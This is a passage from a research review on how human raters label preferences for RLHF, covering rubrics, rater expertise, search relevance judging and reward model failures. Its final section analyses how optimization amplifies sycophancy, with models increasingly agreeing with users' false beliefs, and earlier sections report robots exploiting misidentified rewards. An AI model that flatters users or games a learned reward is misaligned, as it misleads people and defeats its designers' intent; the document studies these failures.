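| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10, 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10, 10 | None |
| Question about immediate outcomes | Partial return | 9, 9 | Small (p < 0.05) |
| Question about decision-making | Regret | 9, 9 | Not significant |

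The p-values overstate the evidence because the tests treat each choice as independent. In most rows, all the choices in a group came from only nine or ten people, and one person's choices tend to be similar.

In the version of the game with random tunnels, the researchers asked ten people "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping to direct them toward the expected outcome. The wording had no significant effect in that direction, but it significantly shifted choices toward regret. The researchers study preference models, yet they did not correctly predict the effect of this small change in wording.

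The row on the new game matters most in practice, because a designer can't train raters on the hidden objective but can train them on a practice task where the reward is known. People who had learned to judge by partial return in the van game kept doing so in a spaceship game with different rewards, but people who had learned to calculate regret did not. The regret group reported more trouble concentrating and following the rule, and the researchers suspect fatigue. There was also less room to improve, because untrained people already followed regret more closely than trained people followed partial return.

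In most cases, agents trained on the steered labels came close to the best possible result more often than agents trained on the control group's labels. Training people in partial return within the same game was an exception. Those people followed the rule better, but agents trained on their labels did comparatively poorly, which the researchers attribute to the reward being hard to identify from such labels.

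Designers can reword the question or train raters on a practice task without a formula, but the experiments tested these methods only on people who had learned one. The results show that designers can influence how raters turn a known objective into choices, but not that a better question helps raters discover an objective they have only read about.

Raters' beliefs about how their labels will be used can also change the labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their answers when they thought an AI would learn from them, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it a norm. Telling raters that their answers will train a model can therefore affect how they label, even if the designer doesn't mean it as an instruction.

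### Having a feature and breaking a rule

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found that people answer differently when asked whether a dog is large than when asked whether it breaks an apartment building's ban on large dogs, even though the two answers should match.

The researchers wrote four fictional codes covering office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. One group of online workers never saw the code and only said whether each feature was present. If a worker said yes to any feature, the researchers counted the item as a violation for that worker. Another group read the code and said whether the item violated it, then picked the features that justified the verdict. For each code, the researchers used 2,000 items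 and had 20 people in each group judge each item.

People who judged the rule found fewer violations than people who judged the features. On average, the share of workers whose answers amounted to "violation" was 15 to 20 percentage points lower for meals and dogs, and up to 8 points lower for clothing and comments. The two groups differed significantly on 37.8% of all meals and on 63% of the meals where workers had disagreed substantially about the features, but on only 3.5% of comments.

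Some of this gap could come from combining the answers to three questions. If workers wrongly see each feature in 5% of harmless items, and these errors are independent, they will flag about 14% of harmless items for at least one feature. But the group that judged the rule also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often, so combining answers can't explain the whole gap.

Balagopalan and colleagues tested several other explanations for the gap between factual answers and verdicts. One was that people who know the rule might picture a different situation, since an outfit can show a lot of skin for an office but not for a party. The researchers therefore had a third group answer the factual questions after learning the context, for example that the clothes should be suitable for an office or school. This group's answers still differed significantly from the verdicts. For meals and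 dogs, the context made no significant difference to the factual answers, and for comments it increased the share of items with a significant gap from about 4% to 10%. Asking whether an item complied with the code rather than violated it made no significant difference, and neither did asking for the verdict before or after the features.

The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when judging violations. Wrongly finding a violation may harm the dog's owner, while wrongly calling the dog large only misdescribes it. The experiment doesn't test this motive directly, but the explanation fits the direction of the gap and the generally larger gap on contentious items.

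Models trained on the factual labels also predicted more violations than people did when judging the rule. This reduced accuracy as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or removing 50% to 95% of the data.

The right set of labels depends on the designer's purpose. A designer who wants to predict how people would enforce a pet policy needs the verdicts, and one who wants to count large dogs needs the factual answers. Using one set in place of the other introduces a systematic error that more raters won't remove.

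This complicates the common practice of making vague objectives precise by asking raters about one rule at a time. In a 2022 DeepMind project by Glaese and colleagues, raters were asked whether replies broke individual rules, such as a ban on threatening statements or on financial advice. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) suggests that such questions treat the rater as someone who detects an objective fact. But if people judge text as they judged meals and dogs, they will say yes less often when asked whether a reply violates the rule on financial advice than when asked whether it contains financial advice.

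### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria with an explanation of how to judge each one. Raters can use it to reach one overall verdict or to score each criterion separately. Rubrics have become popular for judging AI-written text because "better" is hard to define.

In a small experiment in *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that the content of a rubric can matter more than who applies it. Two people with experience in evaluating language models judged 100 pairs of responses, once with rubrics by human experts and once with rubrics by Gemini, Google's language model. Gemini also judged the pairs with both kinds of rubric.

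| Who judged | With human-written rubrics | With Gemini's rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

Replacing the rubric lowered accuracy by about 30 percentage points for both people and the AI, compared with 7 to 9 points for replacing the people with the AI. The human experts wrote their criteria as yes-or-no questions from the user's request, without seeing the responses. They included requirements that the request only implied, such as rest breaks in a walking tour for elderly people.

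One case shows how a rubric can reverse a verdict. A user had asked for a grotesque, fetishistic description of a real celebrity's body. The human-written rubric required the model to refuse. The AI-written rubric left out safety and required the details the user wanted, so anyone who followed it had to accept the explicit text and reject the refusal.

Everyone in the experiment judged with a rubric, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from good rubrics improving people's judgments and how much from bad ones making them worse. The benchmark is also weighted toward difficult cases, including many where the worse response is longer, better formatted or more confident, so the effect would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs.

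Clearer instructions can also make raters agree more. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), three experts judged each answer to questions about images. They had trouble with answers that contained no false statement but left out nearly everything, such as "this is a photo of a person" in response to a request for a detailed caption. After the researchers improved the instructions, the share of unanimous verdicts on correctness rose from 61% to 75%, and the share of comparisons without disagreement rose from 63% to 75%. Agreement would have risen whether the instructions said to count such answers as correct or as incorrect. The raters came to share a standard, but whether it is the right one depends on what the designer wants from a caption.

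Raters who are given a written rule don't always apply it. In *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), people read a content policy and decided whether an image violated it. The policies differed in small clauses that could change the answer, and the instructions told people to follow the text and ignore their own preferences and general ideas of what is safe. In a separate task, people judged whether the official answer was reasonable. They accepted official answers more often than people in the first task reached them unaided, so some of the mistakes probably came from overlooking a clause rather than objecting to it. Raters are more likely to overlook a clause when the policy is long.

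### Scoring criteria separately

Splitting a judgment into criteria doesn't always reduce disagreement. Raters in Cao and colleagues' experiment agreed far more often on which response had more of a single quality than on which was better overall. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) found the opposite when people scored students' written answers. On the economics tasks, raters disagreed on most individual criteria, perhaps because they expected different things from the students, but their total scores were more consistent. The medical tasks showed a similar pattern.

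The two results are less contradictory than they seem, because Cao and colleagues' raters compared two texts, while the essay raters had to decide how much was enough for a given score, and people can set different thresholds. Adding up scores also hides disagreement. If one rater gives an answer 3, 1 and 2 points on three criteria and another gives 1, 3 and 2, they disagree about what the student did well, but a reward model trained on the totals would get a 6 from both.

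Studies of AI judges offer some further evidence, though it may not apply to people. In *ResearchQA* (2025), which covers scholarly questions from 75 fields, the best AI judge agreed less with experts than the experts did with one another. Adding a rubric reduced this gap from 12.7 to 9.6 percentage points.

In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) changed the rubrics for AI judges while the human scores stayed the same. They added background and three examples of good, middling and poor essays, and had the AI score each criterion separately. On one set of essays, these changes raised the rank correlation with human raters on word choice from 0.45 to 0.55 for GPT-4o, but lowered it from 0.55 to 0.51 for Llama 3.1.

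Huynh and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Wu and Quinn in which more specific instructions made crowd workers more accurate, and concrete examples helped particularly when workers lacked relevant knowledge. People who already know the subject may gain little from the same guidance.

### Detail against judgment

Detailed instructions state part of the designer's objective, so raters can reproduce what the designer wrote, including any omissions. Under Yuan and colleagues' rules for the left turn, if both cars arrive safely, the faster one wins unless the speeds are nearly equal. A car that cuts closely in front of another therefore beats one that waits, if there is no collision. A worker who thinks the car that cut in drove badly has to ignore that opinion or break the rules.

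Written goals can also include things that raters can't judge. Yuan and colleagues told workers that a walking robot should go as far as possible "while minimizing energy costs". Energy use is hard to see in a video, and the rules that followed didn't explain how to compare it, so that part of the objective probably had little influence on the labels.

Two careful authors can also write different rubrics for what seems to be the same objective. Huynh and colleagues used two sets of human scores for the same essays. One set's rubric excluded writing conventions, while the other's made them a separate criterion. The two groups of raters could therefore have ranked the essays differently even if they followed their instructions perfectly.

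A general description avoids these problems by relying on the rater's own sense of what is good. Raters can then respond to cases that nobody anticipated, but they can also drift toward a standard of their own, as raters did in 2019 when they rewarded copied summaries.

Whether a detailed rule or a general description produces better labels depends on how much raters' errors overlap. Suppose a detailed rule gives the designer's preferred answer on 85% of pairs, and raters follow it 98% of the time. One rater will then match the designer on about 84% of pairs, and a majority of five on 85%, because they all repeat the rule's mistakes. Suppose instead that raters with only a general description are each right 75% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority of five is right on about 90% of pairs, which is better than the rule. If they tend to make the same errors, taking a majority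 helps much less, and the rule may produce better labels.

Detailed instructions nearly always appear to work better, because researchers usually measure agreement with their own labels or among the raters, and both rise when everyone follows the same text. *Safe RLHF* (2023) took some account of this. It required annotators to match at least 90% of an answer key, and it accepted a batch of labels only if at least 90% of a sample agreed with the research team's judgment. It did not aim for 100%, partly because of cost and partly because complete agreement could bring more of the team's biases into the data.

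Designers can look for omissions in the rules by asking raters two questions about a sample of pairs: which clip is better under the rules, and which one they would choose themselves. If raters' two answers often differ for the same reason, the rules probably lack something. In the driving task, many workers might say that the faster car won under the rules but drove too close to other cars. The designer can then decide whether to add distance to other cars to the rules. This method requires an extra answer per pair and finds only omissions that raters can see and care about.

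## Do more expert raters come closer to the objective?

When instructions leave something out, raters rely on what they already know, so designers often look for raters who know more. But "expert" can refer to two kinds of knowledge. A doctor knows whether a medical answer is correct, while the person who asked the question knows what the answer is for. Researchers who evaluate search engines have studied the two separately.

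To compare search engines, researchers run the same queries on each one and ask raters which of the returned documents are relevant. An engine scores well if it puts relevant documents near the top. The objective is what the person who typed the query wanted to find, and raters often have only a few words to infer it from.

### Knowing the subject and knowing the request

*Relevance assessment* (Bailey, Craswell and colleagues, 2008) compared three groups of raters. "Gold" judges were experts in the search task and had written the queries. "Silver" judges were experts who had not written the queries, and "bronze" judges were non-experts who had not written them either. Comparing gold with silver therefore shows the effect of knowing the request, and comparing silver with bronze shows the effect of expertise.

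Agreement between the three groups was low. Replacing one group's labels with another's changed the search engines' scores and rankings slightly but consistently. Bailey and colleagues concluded that bronze judges may not be able to replace the other two groups, and that gold judges are preferable. Clough, Sanderson and colleagues (2012) found in *Examining the Limits of Crowdsourcing for Relevance Assessment* that non-experts' labels were good enough to tell good engines from bad ones, but made the best engines harder to tell apart.

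Subject knowledge also helps raters guess what a searcher wants. Clough and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Kinney and colleagues in which non-specialists made significant errors, partly because they understood the queries differently from experts. The non-specialists rated more accurately when experts described what the searcher was looking for.

The search experiment that most resembles RLHF is a 2013 study by Chouldechova and Mease. *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments* (Sakai, Tao and colleagues, 2023) summarizes it. Raters saw two pages of Google results side by side and chose the one they thought was better. People judging results for their own queries identified the better page more reliably than people judging results for someone else's.

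### Different labels, similar rankings

Raters can disagree about many documents and still rank search engines in nearly the same order. Voorhees, in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000), tested this on data from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of search evaluations. One rater had judged the documents for each query, and two others rejudged a sample.

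Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, repeated Voorhees's experiment on newer data and summarized the original results. The overlap between Voorhees's raters was only 0.36, where 1 means identical judgments. But search engine rankings based on different raters' labels had a Kendall's tau of 0.89, so about 19 in 20 pairs of engines came out in the same order.

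For example, suppose one rater considers documents 1 to 4 relevant and another considers documents 3 to 6 relevant. They agree on only two of the six documents that either chose.

| | Documents returned | Relevant for the first rater | Relevant for the second rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine A | 1, 3, 4, 5, 7 | 1, 3, 4 | 3, 4, 5 |
| Engine B | 2, 6, 8, 9, 10 | 2 | 6 |

Engine A wins by three documents to one with both raters, because it finds more of what each of them wants.

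With other documents, the raters might have disagreed about the winner too, but averaging over many queries makes this unlikely. Suppose each engine returns ten documents per query, and any rater has a 60% chance of finding each of A's documents relevant and a 50% chance for each of B's. If these judgments are independent, A has more relevant documents on a single query 59% of the time, B has more 25% of the time, and they tie the rest of the time. Over 50 queries, A comes out ahead about 99.9% of the time, whichever rater judges the documents.

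Averaging doesn't remove systematic errors, though. If raters who don't know a subject credit any page that repeats the query's words, a search engine that mostly matches words will score too high on every query.

### When nobody knows what the searcher wanted

Parry and colleagues used 43 queries that people had typed into Bing, without the detailed descriptions of each request that Voorhees's raters had worked from. Eight search researchers judged the documents again, two per query, using four grades of relevance instead of two. Overlap was only 0.15, but the tau between rankings of engines was 0.897, almost the same as the tau Voorhees had found.

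All eight raters were search specialists, but they often disagreed. Even when Parry and colleagues reduced the four grades to relevant and not relevant, kappa between the two new raters was only 0.34 to 0.47, depending on the group of queries. Neither these raters nor the original ones had typed the queries, so nobody in the experiment knew what the searchers had wanted.

One query was "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is a speech disorder). One rater imagined a searcher who wanted to know how cerebral palsy would affect their brother or sister. Another imagined a medical reader who knew the terms and needed only the specific types. That rater found almost none of the documents relevant. Agreement on this query was close to chance, with a kappa of 0.06.

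More medical knowledge would not have settled this disagreement, because both readings make sense. It might even have made matters worse if medical experts tend to picture a searcher who knows as much as they do. A page that explains dysarthria in plain words is useless to a specialist but may be what a worried relative needs.

A description doesn't remove all ambiguity either. On the query "is cdg airport in main paris", both raters thought the searcher wanted to know how far the airport was from the city, and both reserved the top grade for pages that said so briefly. But only one of them gave partial credit to pages that just mentioned that the airport was near Paris, so kappa was low (0.08). Parry and colleagues also gave raters fixed descriptions for three queries. Agreement still varied considerably between queries, which the researchers attribute mainly to ambiguity in the queries.

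### Telling good systems from very good ones

Disagreement between raters matters more when the systems are close in quality. To see how well a person would do as a search engine, Parry and colleagues ranked documents by the new raters' average grades and scored this ranking against the original labels. The ranking scored 0.81 on nDCG, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and rewards putting the most relevant documents first. The best engines already scored between 0.78 and 0.80.

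An engine that scored well above 0.81 would probably be matching the original raters' opinions rather than finding better documents. Some engines may already do this to a degree. When Parry and colleagues switched to the new labels, several engines that used large language models, or had learned from them, fell in the ranking.

Clough and colleagues found that non-experts also struggled to judge how good a system was. The researchers compared two search engines for the UK's National Archives on 48 popular queries. An archive employee with two history degrees and 73 online workers judged the top ten results for each query. The researchers gave raters a one- or two-sentence description of each request, so the workers' main disadvantage was knowing less about the archive and its subjects.

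| | Expert | Online workers |
|---|---|---|
| Engine A: share of top ten results judged relevant | 81% | 77% |
| Engine B: share of top ten results judged relevant | 51% | 63% |
| Engine A: satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| Engine B: satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | 2.6 | 4.1 |

Both the expert and the workers found more relevant results with engine A, so the archive would have made the same choice either way. But engine A's lead was 30 percentage points for the expert and 14 for the workers, who were almost equally satisfied with both engines. The gap in quality scores was largest on queries where the searcher wanted a particular page on the archive's website. These queries have a right answer, so the workers probably missed faults rather than just having different tastes.

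Across queries where people wanted to learn about a topic, the workers' scores for engine A were essentially uncorrelated with the expert's (−0.03), while for engine B the correlation was 0.52. Clough and colleagues conclude that good results are harder for non-experts to judge. But the scores for engine A may have varied too little to correlate strongly, as with the humanoid robots.

The study had only one expert. The workers earned four cents for judging ten documents, or less than a dollar an hour, which gave them little reason to be careful. Some of the difference between them and the expert may therefore be due to effort rather than expertise.

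### Query owners make mistakes too

Sakai and colleagues separated expertise from effort more clearly. Seven researchers wrote 50 queries that reflected their own interests and judged 10,333 query-document pairs. Two other groups, five university students (most in a master's program) and five professional labelers, judged the same pairs after reading the researchers' descriptions of what they were looking for.

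The table covers the half of the queries for which everyone saw the documents in the same order, but the times for students and professionals cover all 50 queries. The kappa gives large disagreements more weight than small ones.

| Raters | Seconds per document | Kappa with query owners | Tau with the owners' ranking of search engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query owners | 26 | – | – |
| Professional labelers | 41 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
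| Students | 21 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

The professionals' ranking of the engines was closer than the students' to the owners' ranking, though neither group had written the queries. Sakai and colleagues suggest that professionals have more experience and a reputation to protect, and conclude that motivation and training may matter more than whether a rater wrote the query. The evidence for this is moderate, because the difference in kappa was not statistically significant and the comparison covered only 18 sets of search results from four teams.

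The researchers also had the owners look again at 218 documents that the owners had called irrelevant but both outsiders had called relevant, with at least one choosing "highly relevant". The owners changed their minds about 102 of them, or 47%. In many cases, they said they didn't know why they had missed the document the first time.

On the second look, the owners had far fewer documents to read and knew that both outsiders had considered these documents relevant, which may have made the owners more attentive or more willing to give in. The results also varied between owners. One kept 13 of 15 verdicts, while another changed 27 of 34.

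The result still shows that people who know exactly what they want can fail to recognize it, especially when they have about 200 documents to review. But accepting the outsiders' verdicts instead would not have been a good solution, because those verdicts were wrong on 53% of the 218 documents by the owners' final judgment.

A designer also can't correct labels from outsiders, the people who didn't make the request, by assuming they are always too generous or always too strict. In this study, outsiders called more documents relevant than the owners did, but in a 2002 study by Sormunen, which Sakai and colleagues cite, the owners were more lenient.

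### Trained annotators and the general public

In companies that train chatbots, "expert" often means someone who has learned the company's standards. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024), two groups compared 209 pairs of chatbot answers to questions about general knowledge, logic, mathematics and other subjects. One group were highly educated in-house annotators who had been through several rounds of training, and the other were people hired from the general public. Both groups could choose either answer or call the two equal.

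The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. In the other 25.5%, one group saw a difference where the other saw a tie. When the researchers left ties out, the groups agreed on 77% of pairs and gave opposite verdicts on 6.5%. These figures imply that when both groups chose a side, they chose the same one about 92% of the time. Training therefore seems to have mainly affected which differences people noticed or thought mattered.

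The experiment doesn't show which group was more accurate, because it had no answer key. The in-house annotators may have caught errors that the public missed, or they may have learned to care about details that users don't mind.

Yan and colleagues also compared the in-house annotators with an AI judge based mainly on GPT-4 and found 64% agreement. This figure isn't comparable with the 70% agreement between the two human groups, although they present it as a drop, because the AI comparison used 85 pairs selected with a focus on cases where the two human groups disagreed. On these difficult pairs, the AI agreed with the in-house annotators more often than with the public (64% against 44%). This suggests that the AI's standards were closer to those of the trained group, but not that AI judges are less reliable than people.

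For summaries, the gap between experts and the public can be much wider. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) cites two studies in which crowd workers' ratings of summaries did not correlate with experts'. Gooding and Mansoor treat raters with linguistic training as the standard, as researchers in this field usually do. That makes sense for detecting incoherent or inaccurate writing, but a linguist doesn't necessarily know what a particular reader needs from a summary.

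Experts don't share a single standard either. Gooding and Mansoor cite research showing that expert ratings of summaries became reliable only after the experts met to settle their differences. Like other raters, experts agree less on harder pairs. In the study by Stiennon and colleagues, the researchers agreed with one another on about 80% of the easiest pairs but only 65% of the hardest. Experts may therefore agree least on the close comparisons for which a designer is most likely to consult them.

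### When a task needs no expertise

Some comparisons need no special knowledge. In *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback*, Balsells, Torne and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated agent to navigate four rooms with narrow doorways. Raters judged which of two positions was closer to the goal. The researchers trained the agent separately on labels from each of four sources.

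| Source of labels | Annotators | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 66 | 445 |
| Mostly computer science and robotics experts | 29 | 752 |
| One person with no technical background | 1 | 327 |
| One expert who knew the project and the algorithm well | 1 | 341 |

The agent learned the task from all four sources, and Balsells and colleagues report that it performed no worse with labels from non-experts. Anyone who can see the rooms can tell which position is closer, so a robotics degree adds little. The raters also knew the goal, so they didn't have to guess what the designer wanted.

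The experiment is a weak test of the labels themselves, because the paper doesn't report how often each group was right. The online workers had also passed a check on four questions with known answers, and the researchers had excluded 12 people who didn't meet their requirements. The learning method also tolerates mistakes because it uses the labels only to suggest intermediate targets, as in Zhou and colleagues' maze experiment.

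### Choosing between an expert and the requester

Whether an expert or a well-informed non-expert is the better rater depends on how ambiguous the request is. Suppose a request has two plausible readings, and in 40% of answer pairs, the reading determines which answer is better. The table compares three raters who differ in how often they judge the subject correctly and whether they know which reading is right.

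| Rater | Correct about the subject | Knows the right reading | Matches the requester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert without a description | 95% | Guesses, right half the time | 77% |
| Non-expert with a description | 80% | Yes | 80% |
| Expert with a description | 95% | Yes | 95% |

In this example, a one-sentence description from the requester raises the expert's accuracy by 18 percentage points, which is more than the gap in subject knowledge between the expert and the non-expert. Experts who could guess the right reading more than about 58% of the time would do better than the non-expert even without a description.

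Subject knowledge is worth paying for when the faults are hard to see, as with the archive's weaker search engine, or when an answer can be wrong in ways only a specialist would notice. Research tools and critiques can supply part of this knowledge, but not the requester's purpose. Experts are less useful when the right answer is obvious to anyone, and they can do harm if they judge an answer by their own needs instead of the requester's.

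Designers could have non-experts label most items and send only the disputed ones to an expert or requester. In the archive study, the more online workers disagreed with one another on a query, the more their average tended to differ from the expert's (a correlation of 0.54). This approach would miss errors that all the non-experts share.

The requester can also rule on selected cases. Sakai and colleagues sent 218 documents back to the query owners, about 4% of those the owners had judged under the same conditions, and nearly half needed a new label. The owners had rejected all 218 and the outsiders had accepted them, so the owners may also have wrongly accepted other documents. Sakai and colleagues recommend hiring motivated outsiders in addition to the query owners, because each group finds relevant documents that the other misses.

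Often neither a patient nor a doctor can judge a medical explanation alone, because the patient may not know whether it is correct and the doctor may misjudge what the patient wanted to know. Asking the patient to state the purpose and the doctor to check the answer against it combines the patient's knowledge of the question with the doctor's knowledge of the facts.

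## Does accurate labeling produce the intended behavior?

Better descriptions, expert raters and rulings from the requester can all raise label agreement, but higher agreement doesn't always produce better systems. In the walking-robot study by Metcalf and colleagues, agents trained on crowd labels fell behind just as the raters began to agree more with one another. Label agreement covers only the pairs that raters saw, and training may select behavior unlike anything in those pairs.

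### Correct labels, failed robots

Training can fail to produce the intended behavior even without rater error. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) had a program label 52,326 pairs of clips by the true reward for each of three simulated robot tasks. They trained reward models on these labels and measured each model's held-out accuracy, or how often it predicted the label on pairs kept out of its training. They then trained robots on the learned rewards.

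| Task | Held-out accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In most of the feeding clips, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so moving it further back also brought it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to reward moving back. That rule ranked the recorded clips well, but it rewarded the trained robot for moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In all three tasks, the learned reward rated the failed behavior higher than the behavior of the robot trained on the true reward, so the failures did not happen because the robots were poorly trained.

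### Searching for high scores

Bakshi and Bose saw a similar failure with the human drawer labels that matched the true ranking on 97.6% of decided pairs. Their robot arm didn't learn from the reward model in advance. It used the model to plan, repeating these steps throughout each run:

1. Take the next 20 moves that a policy copied from demonstrations would make.
2. Create 256 variants of this plan by adding random noise.
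3. Simulate each variant and add up the reward model's scores.
4. Average the variants, giving more weight to those with higher scores.
5. Carry out the first move of the average, then start again.

A variant's weight is proportional to $\exp(\text{score}/\lambda)$, where a lower $\lambda$ means a harder search. If one variant scores 0.1 more than another, it gets about 3% more weight at $\lambda = 3$, but about 22,000 times as much at $\lambda = 0.01$. Hard search therefore follows the top-scoring plan almost exclusively. The simulation used the true physics, so the arm never failed because its movement was predicted wrongly.

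| How the arm chose its moves | True return | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| Copied policy, no planning | 898 | 10 of 10 |
| Plain average of the variants | 852 | 10 of 10 |
| Hard search, true reward | 1,090 | 10 of 10 |
| Gentle search, 300 human labels | 851 | 20 of 20 |
| Hard search, 300 human labels | 216 | 0 of 20 |
| Hard search, 500 synthetic labels | 504 | 11 of 20 |

Hard search improved on the copied policy when it used the true reward, but with the reward model trained on human labels, the arm pulled about 10 centimeters short of the handle. Gentle search with that model opened the drawer every time, but it did no better than a plain average that ignored the model, so the human labels didn't help even when they did no harm.

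Using 500 pairs labeled by the two researchers didn't help either. When a synthetic labeler with deliberate random errors labeled the same 500 pairs, the resulting reward model led to the drawer being opened in 11 of 20 runs, although that labeler matched the true ranking on only 86% to 88% of pairs.

Bakshi and Bose also tested the Uni-RLHF crowd labels, which matched the true ranking on 73% of pairs for the running Cheetah and 64% for the one-legged Hopper. With the reward model trained on these labels, harder search lowered the Cheetah's true return from 480 to 262, while the copied policy earned 412. With the true reward, harder search raised the return from 884 to 980. Hopper's return fell from 468 to 356 with the reward model, but the reward model was not the only cause. The return also fell with the true reward, from 575 to 396, because a 20-step plan was often too short to predict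 a fall.

### What the ties left out

One researcher's 300 drawer labels included 55 ties. The other 245 had 97.6% agreement, so about six were wrong. Bakshi and Bose trained new reward models on the same pairs to find out whether the failure was caused by these errors, the ties or the smaller number of decided pairs.

| Training data | Drawer opened under hard search |
|---|---|
| Human labels, including 55 ties | 0 of 20 |
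| All 300 pairs in their true order | 6 of 10 |
| The same, with 55 random pairs left out | 6 of 10 |
| Only the 245 decided pairs, in their true order | Never |

Correcting the errors didn't help, and losing 55 random pairs did no visible harm. The arm needed labels showing which clip was better in the pairs that the person couldn't tell apart. This makes sense because the planner chooses among small variations of one plan, which are also close comparisons. If a labeler guesses on close pairs but picks the better clip slightly more than half the time, many labels together still show which clip is better, while ties don't. This slight accuracy on close pairs probably helped the synthetic labeler.

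Ties seemed to help in the first round of the walking-robot study, where small differences in reward meant little, but in the drawer task a small difference could determine whether the hand reached the handle.

Ties didn't always do so much harm. In a task where the arm slides a plate, a researcher tied 17% of the pairs and matched the true ranking on 97.2% of the rest. Hard search then scored 1,066 with the researcher's labels, compared with 499 with synthetic labels on the same pairs. The human evidence comes from two people, who both co-wrote the study, on two simulated tasks. The reward models were small networks, and most results are averages of only ten runs.

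### Why held-out accuracy gave no warning

The reward model trained on one researcher's drawer labels had a held-out accuracy of 97%, the highest in the study. But the held-out pairs came from the same recordings as the training pairs, so this figure didn't measure how well the model ranked the planner's variants.

Bakshi and Bose scored the planner's variants with both the learned and the true reward. The drawer model trained on 500 synthetic labels had 88% held-out accuracy, but the correlation between the two scores was only 0.07. The Hopper model's step-by-step correlation with the true reward was only 0.08 on the labeled data, but the correlation was 0.66 on the planner's variants. Another drawer model, which judged camera images, had 87% held-out accuracy, but the drawer opened in only 1 of 10 runs under hard search.

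The harm a reward model's errors can do depends on how hard the planner searches. Let the gain be the improvement over a plain average of the variants. Bakshi and Bose prove that

$$|\text{true gain} - \text{predicted gain}| \le \sigma_e\, s$$

where $\sigma_e$ is the spread of the reward model's errors across the variants, and $s$ measures how far the weights have moved from equal. Averaging the best 128 of 256 variants gives $s = 1$, while choosing the single best gives $s \approx 16$. In the worst case, the same errors do 16 times as much damage.

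Held-out accuracy is also a poor guide to how much a reward model will improve a language model. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement it produced was below 0.4, and sometimes negative. They measured improvement with a separate reward model rather than human raters.

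Shang and colleagues explain that accuracy counts all errors equally, though some matter much more than others. Misrating an answer that the language model almost never gives has little effect. Underrating a mediocre answer can even help. In one simulation, the best answer was worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the model was much more likely to give the mediocre answer than the best one at first. Training on the true values moved the model to the mediocre answer, where it stalled. When the researchers rated the mediocre answer at −1, the model moved directly to the best one.

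Predicting preferences more accurately may also make no difference to behavior. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* found that, on 12 sets of robot recordings, robots performed similarly when trained with reward models that differed markedly in how well they predicted preferences.

### How optimization amplifies a shared bias

Raters sometimes favor answers that agree with the user even when the user is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training turns such a preference into more frequent agreement. In their idealized model, training changes the probability of each reply $y$ from $\pi_0(y)$ to

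$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{k\, r(y)}$$

where $r(y)$ is the reply's learned reward and $k$ is the optimization pressure, or how strongly training favors high scores.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and 30% of the model's replies agree with it while the rest correct it. Raters choose an agreeing reply over a correction 55% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula gives every agreeing reply a score $\ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20$ higher than every correction. At $k = 10$, the odds of an agreeing reply over a correction are multiplied by $e^{2.0} \approx 7.4$, and 76% of replies agree. If only 1% of replies had agreed at first, the same factor would raise this to about 7%.

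Random errors alone don't have this effect, because they narrow the gap between the two kinds of reply without favoring either.

Even so, a frequent preference for agreement doesn't guarantee that agreement will grow. Suppose 80% of the agreeing replies are mild and beat a correction 70% of the time. The other 20% encourage the user to do something dangerous and win only 1% of the time. Raters then prefer agreement in 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 1% = 56% of comparisons. Relative to corrections, the mild replies score $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$ and the dangerous ones $\ln(0.01/0.99) = -4.60$, so the average for agreement is

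$$0.8 \times 0.85 + 0.2 \times (-4.60) = -0.24$$

Agreeing replies win more often but have a lower average score, because a few very large losses outweigh many narrow wins. As a result, very light optimization makes the model agree slightly less. Stronger optimization makes it agree more, because the mild agreeing replies still have the highest scores.

Under strong optimization, whether the model agrees with a false belief or corrects it depends on which replies score highest. Suppose all agreeing replies score 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5% are excellent and score 3. Raters prefer the agreeing reply in about 70% of comparisons, but strong optimization selects the excellent corrections. The table shows the share of replies that agree with the false belief in this case and in the case with a uniform 55% preference.

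| Optimization pressure $k$ | Uniform 55% preference for agreement | 70% preference, but a few excellent corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 34% | 37% |
| 2 | 39% | 13% |
| 5 | 54% | Under 1% |
| 10 | 76% | Under 1% |

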